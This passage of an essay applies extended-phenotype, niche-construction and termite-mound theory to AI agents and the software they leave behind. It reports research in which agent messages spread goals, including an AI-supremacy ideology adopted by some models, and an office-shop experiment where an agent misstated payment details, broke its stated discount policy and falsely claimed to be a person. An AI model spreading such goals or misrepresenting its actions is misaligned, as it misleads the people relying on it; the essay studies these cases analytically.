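The reviewing model affects the writing model by sending it text. Agents that work together exchange many such messages, and some could affect far more than one correction. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind Viruses* that a message could lead an agent to adopt an idea or goal and pass it on to others. Ideas spread within a team of six agents on one software project, and along a chain of agents that met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings.

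Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, such as a love of whales. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not take up an ideology of AI supremacy in the team, while three other models did. A model's general ability did not reliably predict its susceptibility, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku 4.5 to messages that called for a particular action. Agents with work to do were less likely to pass a message on, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune.

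Messages of this kind did not spread through ordinary posts in a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. On Moltbook itself, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread such messages, but none was very successful. They call the risk real but currently limited. Because they selected their messages for the ability to spread, their experiments give little idea of how often such messages would arise by accident.

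Their results do show that text from one agent can have lasting effects in another agent's files. Those files also have several makers. Whoever wrote the original message affects what the notes contain, and so do the weights of the agent that took the notes, since a different model might have ignored the message.

### Humanity as the maker

One could assign all artifacts to people instead of dividing them among models. Rodrigues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI), Extended Phenotypes, and the Bio-Evolutionary Anthropocene Hypothesis*, calls AI systems an expression of the extended human phenotype. He argues that no current AI system could exist without people, who design the algorithms, build the computers and supply the energy, although people could exist without AI. He allows that future systems that combine technology with living parts might become autonomous. But he distrusts claims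 that AI is already autonomous, because they let companies excuse themselves by saying they lost control. On his view, the agent and the firm's notes file, helper script, monitoring job and web shop would all be part of the human extended phenotype.

Dawkins' rule, however, tests whether alleles make a thing differ and could spread because of the difference, not whether the thing depends on an organism. A cuckoo chick depends entirely on its foster parents for food, but that does not make it part of their phenotype. The wading bird's footprint could not exist without the bird, and Dawkins excludes it too. Rodrigues cites Dawkins but does not identify any human alleles that meet this test for AI systems. Pointing to humanity as a whole is not enough, because something that affects all people equally favours no human allele over its alternatives. The people who build AI systems do differ genetically,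 but the objection to the architect's case applies to them too.

Baumard and colleagues offer the best reply, although they discuss cultural products in general, not AI. They extend their argument about bowerbirds to writing, which is too recent for selection to have favoured the ability to write. They count writing as an extended phenotype of the alleles behind older abilities to communicate and manage resources. By the same reasoning, a coding agent could count as a new means of gaining resources or status.

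Baumard and colleagues also answer the objection that modern products have too many makers with different aims. They treat Notre-Dame in Paris as a joint phenotype whose design was a compromise among its many makers. The higher clergy wanted an imposing building, craftsmen wanted to show their skill, and the townspeople who helped to pay for it had other needs. The web shop would be a similar compromise between the customer, the firm and its engineers.

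This reply helps to explain why people want web shops and why they build agents to write them, but it changes Dawkins' test. A bowerbird whose bower fails to impress loses matings, so selection acts on differences between bowers. If the firm's shop sells badly, there is no good reason to expect any human allele to become rarer. Baumard and colleagues accept that people's evolved minds are adaptive and that particular things people do with them may not be, so a successful shop and a useless one are extended phenotypes for the same reason. Their test then separates things that people make for a purpose from accidental traces, whereas Dawkins' test depends on whether differences between artifacts can affect the alleles behind them.

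A defender could answer that money and status still affect how many children people have. That may be true, but the alleles that make people's AI systems differ would have to affect the number of children in this way, and neither Rodrigues nor Baumard and colleagues give evidence that they do. Even if they were right, the web shop could also be a phenotype of the models' weights, since one trait can have several sets of genes behind it. The human reading would still not help decide which artifacts are part of the agent, because it puts the agent and everything the agent builds in the same category.

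## Niche construction: artifacts as a changed environment for later generations

Dawkins' rule traces an artifact back to the genes or weights that made it differ from other artifacts, whereas niche construction theory is about how the artifact affects the animals that live with it afterwards. A *niche* is the set of conditions that affect whether an organism survives and breeds. When beavers dam a stream, they and their young live beside a pond, which changes how selection acts on their teeth, tails, feeding habits and resistance to disease.

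Lewontin made the idea of niche construction prominent in the 1980s. *An introduction to niche construction theory* credits the Oxford biologist John Odling-Smee with the term. He was also the first to describe *ecological inheritance*, the changed surroundings that one generation leaves to the next. A young beaver inherits its parents' genes and may also inherit their dam, since beaver families often maintain a dam for decades.

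### Two linked equations

Lewontin expressed the idea in two equations, which Tanaka, Godfrey-Smith and Kerr (2021), in *The dual landscape model of adaptation and niche construction*, restate:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(O, E)

O stands for the organism, E for its environment, and dO/dt for the rate at which the organism changes over evolutionary time. The equation for O is uncontroversial, because evolution depends on both what organisms are like and their surroundings. The equation for E departs from the traditional picture, in which the environment stays constant or changes by itself, as the climate does. Lewontin included O in this equation too, so organisms change their environment, which then affects how they evolve. He didn't specify the functions f and g, so the equations can't be used to make predictions until someone fills them in for a particular case.

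Tanaka and colleagues fill them in for bacteria that live with a toxin. P is a strain's ability to break the toxin down, from 0 to 1, and E is the cleanliness of the surroundings on the same scale. Apart from a constant factor, the strain's *fitness*, meaning its success in surviving and multiplying, is

(1 − cP) × (1 − m(1 − E)(1 − P))

Here c is the fitness a strain loses by having the ability, and m is the harm that the toxin does to a strain without it. Tanaka and colleagues plot the case where c is 0.2 and m is 0.5. In the most toxic surroundings, a strain that breaks the toxin down fully has a fitness of 0.8, and a strain that cannot break it down has 0.5. In clean surroundings, the first strain still has 0.8, but the second has 1. Strains that clean their surroundings therefore remove the conditions that gave them their advantage. In the model, strong cleaners then give way to weaker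 ones, which lose less fitness to the ability.

Real bacteria show a similar feedback within a day. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports an experiment in which mutant strains grew together with their ancestor and were sampled about once an hour for ten hours, then again at 24 hours. The mutants generally grew more slowly at first. After three to six hours they gained an advantage, which was larger when they were in the majority. Later they generally did better when the ancestor was in the majority. This pattern suggests that the strains change their shared surroundings in different ways. In some mutants the early and late effects cancelled out, so a single measurement at the end would have missed them.

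### A lag of two generations

A dam or a layer of soil can outlast the animals that made it, so its effects can build up over many generations. In *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction*, Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman modelled this by following two genes. One has a "builder" allele that makes its carriers change the environment. The other has two alleles, A and a, whose success depends on the state of the environment.

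The same three researchers state the simplest version of the link in *Cultural niche construction and human evolution* (2001). The environment contains some resource R, and its amount in generation t is the average frequency x of builders over the last n generations:

R(t) = [x(t) + x(t − 1) + … + x(t − n + 1)] / n

Each animal has two copies of the second gene. Its fitness rises by εR if both copies are A, by ε√(R(1 − R)) if it has one A and one a, and by ε(1 − R) if both are a, where ε sets how much the resource matters. When ε is positive, selection favours A if R is above 0.5 and a if R is below 0.5. In the 2001 paper, building is a learned habit and not a genetic trait, but Laland and colleagues report that the two versions of the model behave alike in nearly all cases if children copy their parents without bias.

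Earthworms, for example, drag organic matter into the soil and gradually enrich it. Suppose that worms with the builder allele do this more than other worms, that allele A suits worms to rich soil, that n is 5 and that ε is 0.3. The builder allele stays at a frequency of 0.2 for a long time, then spreads for a few generations and declines again. These frequencies are invented, and the rest follows from the formula.

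| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the builder allele | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Resource R | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Allele that selection favours | a | a | a | a | A | A | A | A | a |

The builder allele is in the majority from generation 2 to generation 5, but selection favours A from generation 4 to generation 7. In generation 2 the soil is still poor, because the average includes three generations with few builders. If every worm has a baseline fitness of 1, a worm with two copies of A has a fitness of 1.096, about 9% lower than the 1.204 of a worm with two copies of a. In generation 6 builders are a minority again, but the soil is still rich, and worms with two copies of A are about 8% fitter than worms with two copies of a.

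Laland and Sterelny (2006), in *Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction*, call the continued spread of allele A after building has declined *evolutionary momentum*. They also describe *evolutionary inertia*, in which a population that has settled into a stable state needs a long time or unusually strong selection to leave it. In some runs of the 2001 model, A fell below one copy in ten million before the resource had built up enough to favour it, and a small population could lose it altogether.

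It is a simplification to give every generation the same weight. *Niche construction in quantitative traits* lets older contributions count for less, because weather and other forces wear them away. Laland and colleagues' own fuller version is

R(t) = k₁R(t − 1)(1 − cx(t)) + k₂x(t) + k₃

Here k₁ is the share of the old resource that survives, c is the rate at which the population uses it up, k₂ is the amount that builders add, and k₃ is the amount that arrives without them. Suppose k₁ is 0.5, k₂ is 0.4, k₃ is 0.1 and c is zero. If the frequency of builders stays at x, the resource settles at (0.1 + 0.4x)/0.5. It reaches the switching point of 0.5 when x is 0.375, so builders can reverse the direction of selection while they are still a minority.

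### Milk, snails and by-products

The best-known human example is the ability to digest milk as an adult. It depends on certain alleles and is common in populations with a long history of dairy farming. Laland and Sterelny describe a model by the geneticists Marcus Feldman and Luigi Cavalli-Sforza in which the allele for digesting milk became common within about 300 generations only if the children of milk users very reliably became milk users too. In a later statistical comparison of cultures, researchers concluded that dairy farming had spread before the allele did.

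Dairy farming therefore changed selection on people, although genetic differences do not explain why some cultures keep cattle and others don't. Dawkins' rule requires alleles that cause differences in the artifact or practice, so dairy farming would not count as an extended phenotype, whereas niche construction theory does not require such alleles.

Niche construction also includes by-products. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2005), in *On the Breadth and Significance of Niche Construction*, give the example of snails in the Negev desert that eat lichens growing just under the surface of limestone. The snails swallow rock to reach the lichens and excrete it as soil, at a rate of about one metric ton per hectare per year. Making soil doesn't obviously help the snails' alleles spread, so for Dawkins it is like the wading bird's footprints. But the soil determines where many desert plants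 and animals can live.

The philosopher Samir Okasha proposed using "niche construction" only when organisms alter their own niche. Laland and colleagues reply that one activity usually affects several species. When plants colonise bare ground, ragweed makes the soil better for asters and broom sedge, which then make it better for blackberry. An organism can also inherit its surroundings from neighbours that are not its relatives. This is a much looser kind of inheritance than the copying of DNA, and Laland and colleagues leave open whether to call it inheritance.

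The 2001 model suggests that learned practices can have especially strong effects. If only a quarter of children adopt a habit that just one of their parents has, the habit can disappear even if people who have it are about 22% fitter. A practice can also spread despite its effects on survival when children prefer to adopt it. Software development seems closer to the spread of learned practices than to genetic evolution, because engineers can take up a new way of working within months.

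### Where the theory puts the dam

In niche construction, a beaver dam is part of its builders' environment, so it can exert selection on them and their descendants. Wells argues that this explains artifacts better than the extended phenotype does. A dam affects the evolution of many of a beaver's genes, so the effects of a dam-building allele outside the body would seem to include feedback on those other genes. Wells thinks this feedback fits niche construction better than a theory centred on selfish genes.

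Feedback alone does not show that something is outside the body. Harder teeth can change selection on a beaver's jaw muscles, but nobody concludes from this that teeth are part of the environment. The theory places the dam outside the beaver because Lewontin's equations divide the world into organism (O) and environment (E), and a biologist has to make that division before using them. There are good reasons to make it at the beaver's skin, since a dam, unlike teeth, can outlast its builder and pass to other species.

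The two theories are also less opposed than they appear. Laland and colleagues call the act of building a phenotype and the resulting change in the environment an extended phenotype. Dawkins' argument does not require the dam to be part of the beaver's body. A biologist could use Dawkins' rule to explain why beavers build a dam and niche construction to explain what happens to beavers afterwards.

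### Is it a new theory?

*The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) presents the main objections and replies side by side. Laland wrote the paper with four sceptics, and all five agreed that organisms change their environments, that this can affect evolution, and that biologists had studied many such cases before niche construction theory existed. They disagreed about whether evolutionary theory needs to change as a result.

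The sceptics define evolution as change in the frequency of DNA sequences, and they recognise four processes that cause it: natural selection, chance, mutation and migration. Building a dam changes these frequencies only indirectly, by changing which alleles selection favours. A colder climate might do the same, and biologists don't call climate change an evolutionary process. Laland replies that dams, unlike the climate, depend on how many beavers there are and on what beavers have inherited and learned, which ties the environment to the population over many generations.

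The worked example supports Laland on one point, because a population's own history of building produces the delay between the spread of builders and the response of allele A. But this is an ordinary two-gene model with a resource added, and a sceptic can use it without accepting that niche construction is a process on a par with natural selection.

Dawkins made a related complaint in a passage that Laland and Sterelny quote. He writes that "cyclical causation" leaves him cold, because changes in genes can cause changes in bodies but not the other way round. Laland and Sterelny accept this for bodies but not for environments. If animals keep changing their surroundings in the same way, the changed surroundings affect which alleles become common, so changes in the environment do cause genetic change. This seems correct if "genetic change" means a change in the frequency of genes in the population,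 since neither side thinks that a dam changes an individual beaver's DNA.

Sceptics and Laland also disagree about whether niche construction tends to help the organisms that do it. The sceptics point to parasites that compete for a host's resources and so kill it sooner. They argue that natural selection leads to organisms that look designed to maximise their fitness, but that niche construction supports no similar general prediction. Laland accepts that there is no formal general statement yet. He expects niche construction to help the builder on average in the short term, because an animal that altered its surroundings at random would not live long, though the effects may become harmful as they build up.

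The sceptics also ask what niche construction theory predicts that standard theory cannot. Laland says that biologists using the standard approach long believed the alleles for digesting milk had spread before dairy farming, and that researchers sympathetic to niche construction helped to correct this. The sceptics answer that standard theory can explain the corrected history just as easily. They are right, but Laland's claim is about which questions researchers think to ask, and the history of the milk case gives it some support.

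The broad definition causes the most trouble for classifying artifacts because it covers every change that organisms make, including the layer of warm air around a mammal and the effect of a decaying body on the soil. The sceptics object that biologists cannot have neglected niche construction if it includes everything that organisms do. *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* quotes a review in which the biologist Edmund Brodie called it a "straw man" to suggest that biologists thought living things had no influence on selection. Laland answers that hoof prints are worth treating as niche construction only if they provide resources for other organisms, or accumulate and affect selection on later generations.

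An artifact matters as niche construction if it changes the selection acting on its makers or on others, consistently enough and for long enough to make a difference. Both the sceptics and the advocates could apply this test, whatever they call the result.

### When models inherit what models made

Two papers from 2026 apply the term "niche construction" to AI. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the history of AI as long stable periods broken by sudden change. They use niche construction to extend this biological analogy to developments of early 2026, including new ways of coordinating agents and the use of agents in the physical world. They also propose a formula for the fitness of an AI system, a weighted sum of its capability, the trust it earns, its affordability and its compliance with national rules. The weights depend on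 the environment. For example, a regulated European bank might give trust a weight of 0.35, while a Californian start-up might give capability 0.45.

In Lewontin's terms, the formula helps specify f, how the environment affects which AI systems succeed. It takes the environment as given, so it does not specify g, how AI systems affect their environment. Showing niche construction would require evidence that what AI systems build changes the weights buyers use. For instance, a bank might give affordability more weight once agents had built most of the software it needed.

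Dalla Riva's *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* comes closer to supplying g. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. Dalla Riva proves that an ideal model must distinguish two states of the world if its training text differs between them, and loses nothing by merging them if it does not. He observes that language models have begun to alter the world they learn about, since their text enters later training data and their code becomes infrastructure, and he treats this as niche construction. However, his proofs hold the world fixed at one moment, and his experiments with small models test those proofs, not the feedback.

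His result does suggest how the feedback could work. Suppose one training passage in a hundred distinguishes the old version of a programming library from the new one, and text written by models never does. If model-written text grows from nothing to half of the training data, only one passage in two hundred makes the distinction, and a later model would gain about half as much from learning it. Dalla Riva predicts that pressure towards simpler models first removes the distinctions that help the model least, so this one would be at greater risk. The example is an inference from his theorem, and developers could prevent the loss by filtering their data or adding text that makes the distinction.

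The lag from the earthworm example would probably appear here too. Training data that covers many years works like an average over past generations, so the share of model-written text in it would trail the share in newly published text. If models stopped publishing, later models could still learn from their earlier text.

AI companies are a more direct case, because their models work on the software used to build later models. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure covers only new code, whereas a later model's environment is all the code still in the software, old and new.

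Suppose that a company's software starts with no model-written code, models write 80% of new code, and new code replaces 10% of the existing code each month. Model-written code will then pass half of the total in the tenth month. If new code replaced half of the existing code each month, model-written code would do so in the second month.

How much models shape their successors' surroundings depends on how long their code lasts as well as how much of it they write. Suppose that models write 80 of every 100 new lines, but that a fifth of their lines disappear each month, compared with a twentieth of the lines that people wrote. In the long run, models would account for only half of the code.

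Even if models wrote almost all of a company's software, this might not be niche construction in the full sense, because the inherited code would also have to affect which models the company keeps or how it trains them. This could happen if the company tested new models on its own software and the candidates that worked best with Claude's code scored highest. We can't determine whether this happens from the share of merged code that models wrote.

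The code and text a model produced can remain after it is retired, even if its weights leave no descendants, and ecological inheritance does not require the heirs to be relatives. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* describes a theoretical model in which two types of unit change how selection acts on them without reproducing. Under certain conditions, both types persist.

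### What the web firm's next model inherits

The web firm's closest equivalent to a generation is the period in which it uses one model, and its closest equivalent to selection is choosing the next model. No source applies niche construction to the firm's four artifacts, so the conclusions below are inferences.

If the agent consists of the model and its harness, all four artifacts are part of the environment. Zhao and Zhao count an agent's private memory as part of the agent, so on their definition an edit to the notes file would be a change in O instead of E. Lewontin's equations work equally well either way, so the theory cannot show which boundary is right. Once someone has chosen a boundary, the theory can show what an artifact does to later models.

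The notes file changes the conditions for every later session. While the firm keeps the same model, this is more like a change in an animal's development than in its evolution. Laland and Sterelny similarly distinguish a nest's effect on how young birds grow from its effect on which birds survive. The file can affect selection when the firm considers a new model. Its usefulness to a replacement model counted against calling it an extended phenotype under Dawkins' rule, but makes it a good example of ecological inheritance.

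The notes may even make a firm less likely to keep using the model that wrote them. Suppose an expensive model works out the firm's conventions and records them clearly. A cheaper model that could never have worked them out may then do the job well enough, which gives the firm a reason to switch. The expensive model is like the bacteria that clean up the toxin and then lose to strains that do not spend energy on the ability.

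The helper script removes a reason for choosing one model over another. Laland and colleagues call niche construction *counteractive* when it cancels a source of selection. They describe three related species of tree frog that keep their eggs moist, one by laying them in water, another by urinating on them and a third by building a nest of mucus bubbles. All three remove selection for eggs that resist drying out. Before the script existed, the firm needed a model that could convert the customer's product list. Now it can use any model that can run the script. The script probably failed Dawkins' rule because every competing model could have written it, but it changes the firm's next choice whichever model wrote it.

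The monitoring job is counteractive too, but its effect may be unwelcome. If it restarts a crashed site within minutes, customers seldom notice, and the firm has less reason to prefer a model whose sites don't crash. The firm's response could also lag. Suppose the older sites crash once a month on average, a new model's sites crash six times a month, and the new sites make up a fifth of the total. The overall average is only two crashes a month, which might not worry anyone. By the time the new sites are in the majority, the firm may already have changed models again, and it could blame the fragile sites on a model that did not write them.

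The agent has no further contact with the web shop, but the next person or model to work for the customer has to work with the shop as it is. If the agent built it on an unusual framework, the customer has a reason to prefer models that know that framework, and those models may come from a competitor of the company whose model wrote the shop. The effect would fade as other people replaced the original code. If the customer published the code, later models might learn from it during training, including models that never work for the customer.

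## Termite mounds and the upkeep of built structures

The web firm's agent returns to the monitoring job whenever it breaks, much as termites return to repair their mound. According to Turner's idea of the extended organism, such upkeep can make a structure part of its builders. Lewontin's equations start with a division between organism and environment, and Turner offers a way to decide where that division lies.

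### Flows across a boundary

Water constantly seeps into a freshwater fish through its gills, and salts seep out. If nothing opposed these flows, the fish's blood would become more and more dilute. The fish spends energy getting rid of the water and taking salts back in, which keeps the concentration of its blood roughly constant. A dead fish still has its gills, but it no longer does this work, so its salts drain away.

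Turner (2004) argues in *Extended Phenotypes and Extended Organisms* that this kind of work can extend beyond an animal's body. An animal can also control flows of matter and energy in its surroundings, and if it keeps conditions there steady, they function as an organ. He therefore treats surroundings as living to the degree that the organism's own flows dominate those that would occur without it.

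Under this test, a structure is part of an extended organism only if the organism keeps it in a particular condition. Dawkins' rule instead depends on whether alleles make one structure differ from another. The test is also stricter than niche construction, which includes the soil that desert snails excrete. The snails change the ground, but nothing suggests that they keep it in any particular condition, so the soil would not be part of an extended organism.

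### The work of keeping a mound

Turner's main example is the mound of *Macrotermes*, a genus of African and Asian termites that grow fungus for food. The colony lives with its fungus in an underground nest, beneath a mound that is often taller than a person. Few termites spend much time in the mound. *Extended physiology of an insect-built structure* (Turner, 2004) describes it as an organ for exchanging gases, not a place to live.

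The colony needs such an organ because it uses so much oxygen. Turner puts its heat output at 50 to 250 watts, compared with roughly 100 for a resting person. He reports that the air in the nest is exchanged about every twenty minutes and that its oxygen stays 1 to 2 kilopascals below the level outside. This is a modest shortfall, since the pressure of oxygen in air at sea level is about 21 kilopascals.

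An animal releases about 20 kilojoules of heat for each litre of oxygen it uses, so a colony producing 100 watts of heat uses about 0.3 litres a minute, or 6 litres in twenty minutes. If the nest held 400 litres of air (an invented figure) and exchanged it every twenty minutes, those 6 litres would be 1.5% of the air, and oxygen would settle about 1.5 kilopascals below the outside level. If the colony grew to 200 watts with the same nest and ventilation, the shortfall would be 3 kilopascals. The colony would have to exchange the air every ten minutes to bring the shortfall back to 1.5 kilopascals.

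In Turner's account, termites can increase ventilation by building their mound higher. Friction with the ground slows the lowest layer of air, so a taller mound reaches faster wind, which he thought drove air through the nest. On this view, the wind supplies the energy that moves the air, and the colony moves the soil that raises the mound into the wind's path.

About a cubic metre of soil erodes from a termite mound each year, and workers replace it by carrying soil up from deep in the ground. A mound that keeps its shape is therefore more like skin, which the body constantly replaces, than like a finished building.

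*Macrotermes* termites also repair damage quickly. When researchers drilled into mounds in Namibia and left tubes in the holes overnight, the termites sealed the gaps around them so firmly that the tubes resisted tugging.

### The sun moves the air

When Turner wrote his 2004 paper, nobody had reliably and directly measured the air moving inside an intact mound. King, Ocko and Mahadevan built a sensor to do this for *Termite mounds harness diurnal temperature oscillations for ventilation* (2015). The sensor briefly heats a tiny glass bead, and beads on either side detect which way the warm air drifts. They had to remove it within about five minutes each time, because termites attack foreign objects and cover them with building material.

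*Odontotermes obesus*, a fungus-growing termite, builds mounds with thin vertical ridges, called flutes, around a thick central chimney, with tunnels running through both. A study of 25 of these mounds near Bangalore, India, found that the flutes warm faster than the chimney during the day, so air rises in the flutes and sinks in the chimney. At night the flutes cool faster and the flow reverses. Carbon dioxide in the nest built up to nearly 6% during the day, when the flow was weak, and stayed low at night, when the flow was stronger.

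Several results suggest that wind does not drive the airflow inside the mounds. The pores in the walls are only about five thousandths of a millimetre across, so gases can diffuse through them, but pressure pushes hardly any air through. A powerful fan outside a mound made no detectable difference to the flow inside. King and colleagues also ruled out the colony's heat as the main cause, because an abandoned mound had the same daily cycle of airflow, though its flow was slower at night.

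Turner had helped to plan these measurements, according to *How termites ventilate*, an article from Harvard's engineering school. He also co-wrote *Solar powered ventilation of African termite*, which tested the idea on *Macrotermes michaelseni*, the species he had studied. The researchers took 121 measurements in about 30 Namibian mounds and again found that solar heating was the main cause of the airflow. The correlation between air speed and the temperature difference between the centre and the outer tunnels was 0.76, where 1 is perfect. Wind clearly affected the small fluctuations in flow only when it blew faster than about three metres a second. The researchers measured only in April and May, and they suggest that wind may matter more in seasons when termites open tunnels to the outside.

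The Namibian study also raises doubts about how steady conditions in the nest are. Carbon dioxide stayed near 5% day and night. Animals breathe out roughly as much carbon dioxide as the oxygen they take in, so this implies that oxygen was perhaps 3 to 5 kilopascals below the outside level, well beyond Turner's range. Turner had found lower carbon dioxide at other times of year, and the researchers think termites may remodel the walls with the seasons. If so, the colony may regulate its air closely for only part of the year. The daily swings in the Indian mounds are harder to reconcile with close regulation, although the termites evidently tolerate them.

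The abandoned mound is a more basic problem for Turner. If a mound ventilates itself with no termites inside, the colony does not dominate the airflow. But Turner's theory never needed the colony to supply the power, which he had already attributed to the wind. The termites contribute a structure of the right shape. King and colleagues identified the abandoned mound as dead because no termites repaired the holes cut in it. That mound would presumably go on ventilating until erosion ruined it, so a test of whether a structure is still part of a living colony should be based on its upkeep rather than on whether it still works.

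Upkeep is complicated because the mound serves two species. King and colleagues call it an external lung for the termites and the fungus together. Only the termites carry soil, but they do so partly for the benefit of the fungus, which feeds them. *Can we identify general architectural principles that impact the collective behaviour* describes Turner's mound as just as alive as the termites that build it. Turner's scale of degrees supports a weaker claim, that the mound is living to the extent that the colony controls it. The measurements suggest that the colony controls the mound's shape much more than its air.

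### Can an organism adapt to itself?

Turner thought that Dawkins' extended phenotype led to a paradox. Biologists usually say that an organism adapts to its environment, as when a mammal in a cold place evolves thick fur. This assumes that the organism and its environment are separate. But if a beaver's phenotype includes its dam and pond, then a beaver that adapts to its pond seems to be adapting to part of itself.

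He solves this by basing adaptation on physiology instead of genes. Adaptation is a good fit between an organism and the conditions it lives in. The organism can change to suit the conditions, or it can change the conditions to suit itself, as the fish does with its blood and the termites do with their nest. On this view, it is not odd for an organism to fit surroundings it controls, because physiology produces that fit. The extended beaver still has an environment, which begins where its control ends and includes the weather and the rest of the river.

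Dawkins answered Turner, Laland and another critic in the paper that restricted extended phenotypes to candidate adaptations. That restriction removes part of the paradox, since it keeps most of the environment out of the phenotype. The weather doesn't vary with beaver alleles, and neither do most of the beaver's predators. The pond is still both phenotype and environment, but this seems harmless if we ask what an allele adapts to, not what an organism adapts to. An allele for webbed feet can spread because beavers already have ponds, which is no more paradoxical than hard teeth affecting selection for jaw muscles. This reply uses Dawkins' own principle that selection on an allele depends on the other genes present.

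So the paradox affects people who think natural selection fits whole organisms to their surroundings, which Dawkins did not. Turner's theory is still useful without the paradox. In *The Extended Phenotypics Institute*, Dawkins' imagined museum displays the chimneys of termite mounds beside the organs that animals use to exchange heat. He and Turner agree that a mound can do an organ's job, but disagree about what follows from that.

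Dawkins and Turner would probably also disagree about office buildings. Neither theory counts a building as an extension of its architect, in Turner's case because architects seldom maintain what they design. But on Turner's theory, an office could be part of the extended physiology of the people who heat, ventilate and repair it, because they keep its conditions steady, whatever their alleles are.

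### Who makes the corrections?

Turner's test can be adapted to software, although he wrote about living things. A running service does not erode like soil, but it still fails without maintenance, because passwords expire, disks fill up, and other companies change the programs it depends on. A *correction* is any change that fixes such a fault, which excludes new features. The agent's share is the fraction of all corrections in a given period that it makes. Electricity can be ignored for the same reason as the sun, because it keeps the service running but does not repair it.

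In an invented record, the web firm's two running services needed these corrections:

| | By the agent | By the firm's staff | By others | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring job, first six months | 34 | 4 | 2 | 85% |
| Web shop, last month before handover | 27 | 3 | 0 | 90% |
| Web shop, six months after handover | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0% |

By this measure, the monitoring job is largely part of the agent. The web shop was too, until the firm handed it over. It then became part of whatever keeps it running now, though the program itself did not have to change.

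The 85% figure counts all corrections equally. Suppose that the job watches 50 websites, and that each of the agent's 34 corrections restored checks on one site, perhaps because its address had changed. The staff renewed an expired password four times, and the hosting company repaired the whole server twice. The job cannot reach any of the sites without the password or the server, so each of these six corrections restored all 50 checks. The agent then restored 34 checks out of 334, or about 10%. Without the agent, the firm would have lost track of a few sites, but the job would have kept running.

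Who noticed the faults also matters. Suppose the agent fixed 34 of the 40 faults, but staff spotted 20 of those and told it to fix them. The agent then both found and fixed only 14 of the 40, or 35%. This share seems closest to what Turner had in mind, because regulation includes detecting that something has gone wrong. Termites seal a breach without instructions, whereas a builder who mends a wall at the owner's request has not made the house part of his own physiology. If the harness wakes the agent every morning to read the job's logs, the faults it finds there should count as found by the agent, given that the harness is part of the agent.

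The test cannot be applied to an artifact that never needs correcting. If the helper script runs for a year without a fault, the agent's share is zero divided by zero. One could wait until the customer changes the spreadsheet and see who repairs the script, but until then Turner's idea cannot be applied. The test is easier to apply to the notes file, since the agent adds to it and may also remove outdated entries. If nobody else edits the file, the agent's share is 100%, even if it maintains the notes badly.

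### A shop run by an agent

Few published studies have had an AI agent look after something real for weeks. Anthropic ran one, *Project Vend* (2025), with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. For about a month, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office's chat system, and Andon Labs' staff put the goods on the shelves. The agent kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once.

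The agent could find suppliers for unusual requests, and it refused to order harmful items, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also gave many discounts. When an employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic's staff made little sense because nearly all the customers worked there, the agent announced that it would stop offering discounts, but it resumed them within days.

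That episode had the beginnings of regulation. A customer noticed a fault and the agent responded sensibly, but the response did not last. Even if it had worked, the correction would not have counted as the agent's own, because the customer had noticed the fault, not the agent.

On another occasion the agent did recover without help, but not in a way that could be relied on. Around 1 April it began to claim that it was a person who would wear a blazer to deliver goods. It returned to normal after recording a meeting that never took place, in which it was supposedly told that the episode had been an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not fully explain why the episode began or how it ended.

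Later in 2025, Anthropic described a second phase with newer models, better tools and a rule that the agent must check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop largely stopped losing money. Better models probably helped, so the first month's errors are a poor guide to what later agents can do. But people chose the new models, added the tools and wrote the rule. If those changes count as corrections, some of the most important corrections came from outside the agent, and the shop was at least as much part of Anthropic and Andon Labs as of the agent. Anthropic did not count corrections by source, so nobody can calculate the agent's share.

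The experiment shows that an agent can be in charge of something without regulating it. The agent set every price but did little to hold the shop's finances steady. An outside observer who saw it setting prices might have wrongly concluded that it controlled the finances. This is a single case lasting one month, and selling snacks in an office is not much like keeping a server running.

### A boundary that moves

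If upkeep determines which structures are part of an agent, the agent's boundary changes with what it controls. If the firm lets the agent renew passwords, the agent may take over the four corrections that staff made to the monitoring job, and its share of the upkeep rises. If the firm removes the agent's access to the server, its share falls to zero when the next fault appears, even though the job's code hasn't changed. If an agent won a contract to maintain the customer's web shop, the shop would become part of it again.

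Such a boundary suits some purposes. A firm could learn a lot from the agent's share of corrections about which services would decay if it replaced the agent. The share could also help after an accident. If the monitoring job destroyed a day's orders, it would matter whether the agent had been maintaining the job or had not touched it for months.

Upkeep is a bad guide to what to shut down with an agent. When the firm cancels its subscription to the model, the agent stops correcting the monitoring job, so by this test the job stops being part of the agent at the next fault. Yet the job keeps running, as the abandoned mound went on moving air. An operator who shut down only what the agent was maintaining would miss every program it had started and then left alone.

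The test also applies to the agent itself. Engineers repair its harness, restore its access when a login fails and correct its notes. If they find and fix most of the faults that would otherwise stop it working, then by Turner's standard the agent is part of the firm, and the monitoring job belongs to the firm through the agent. The fungus in a termite nest is similar, since it is alive and does work that the termites need, but depends on them to maintain the conditions it needs to grow.

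## Artifacts that serve as memory

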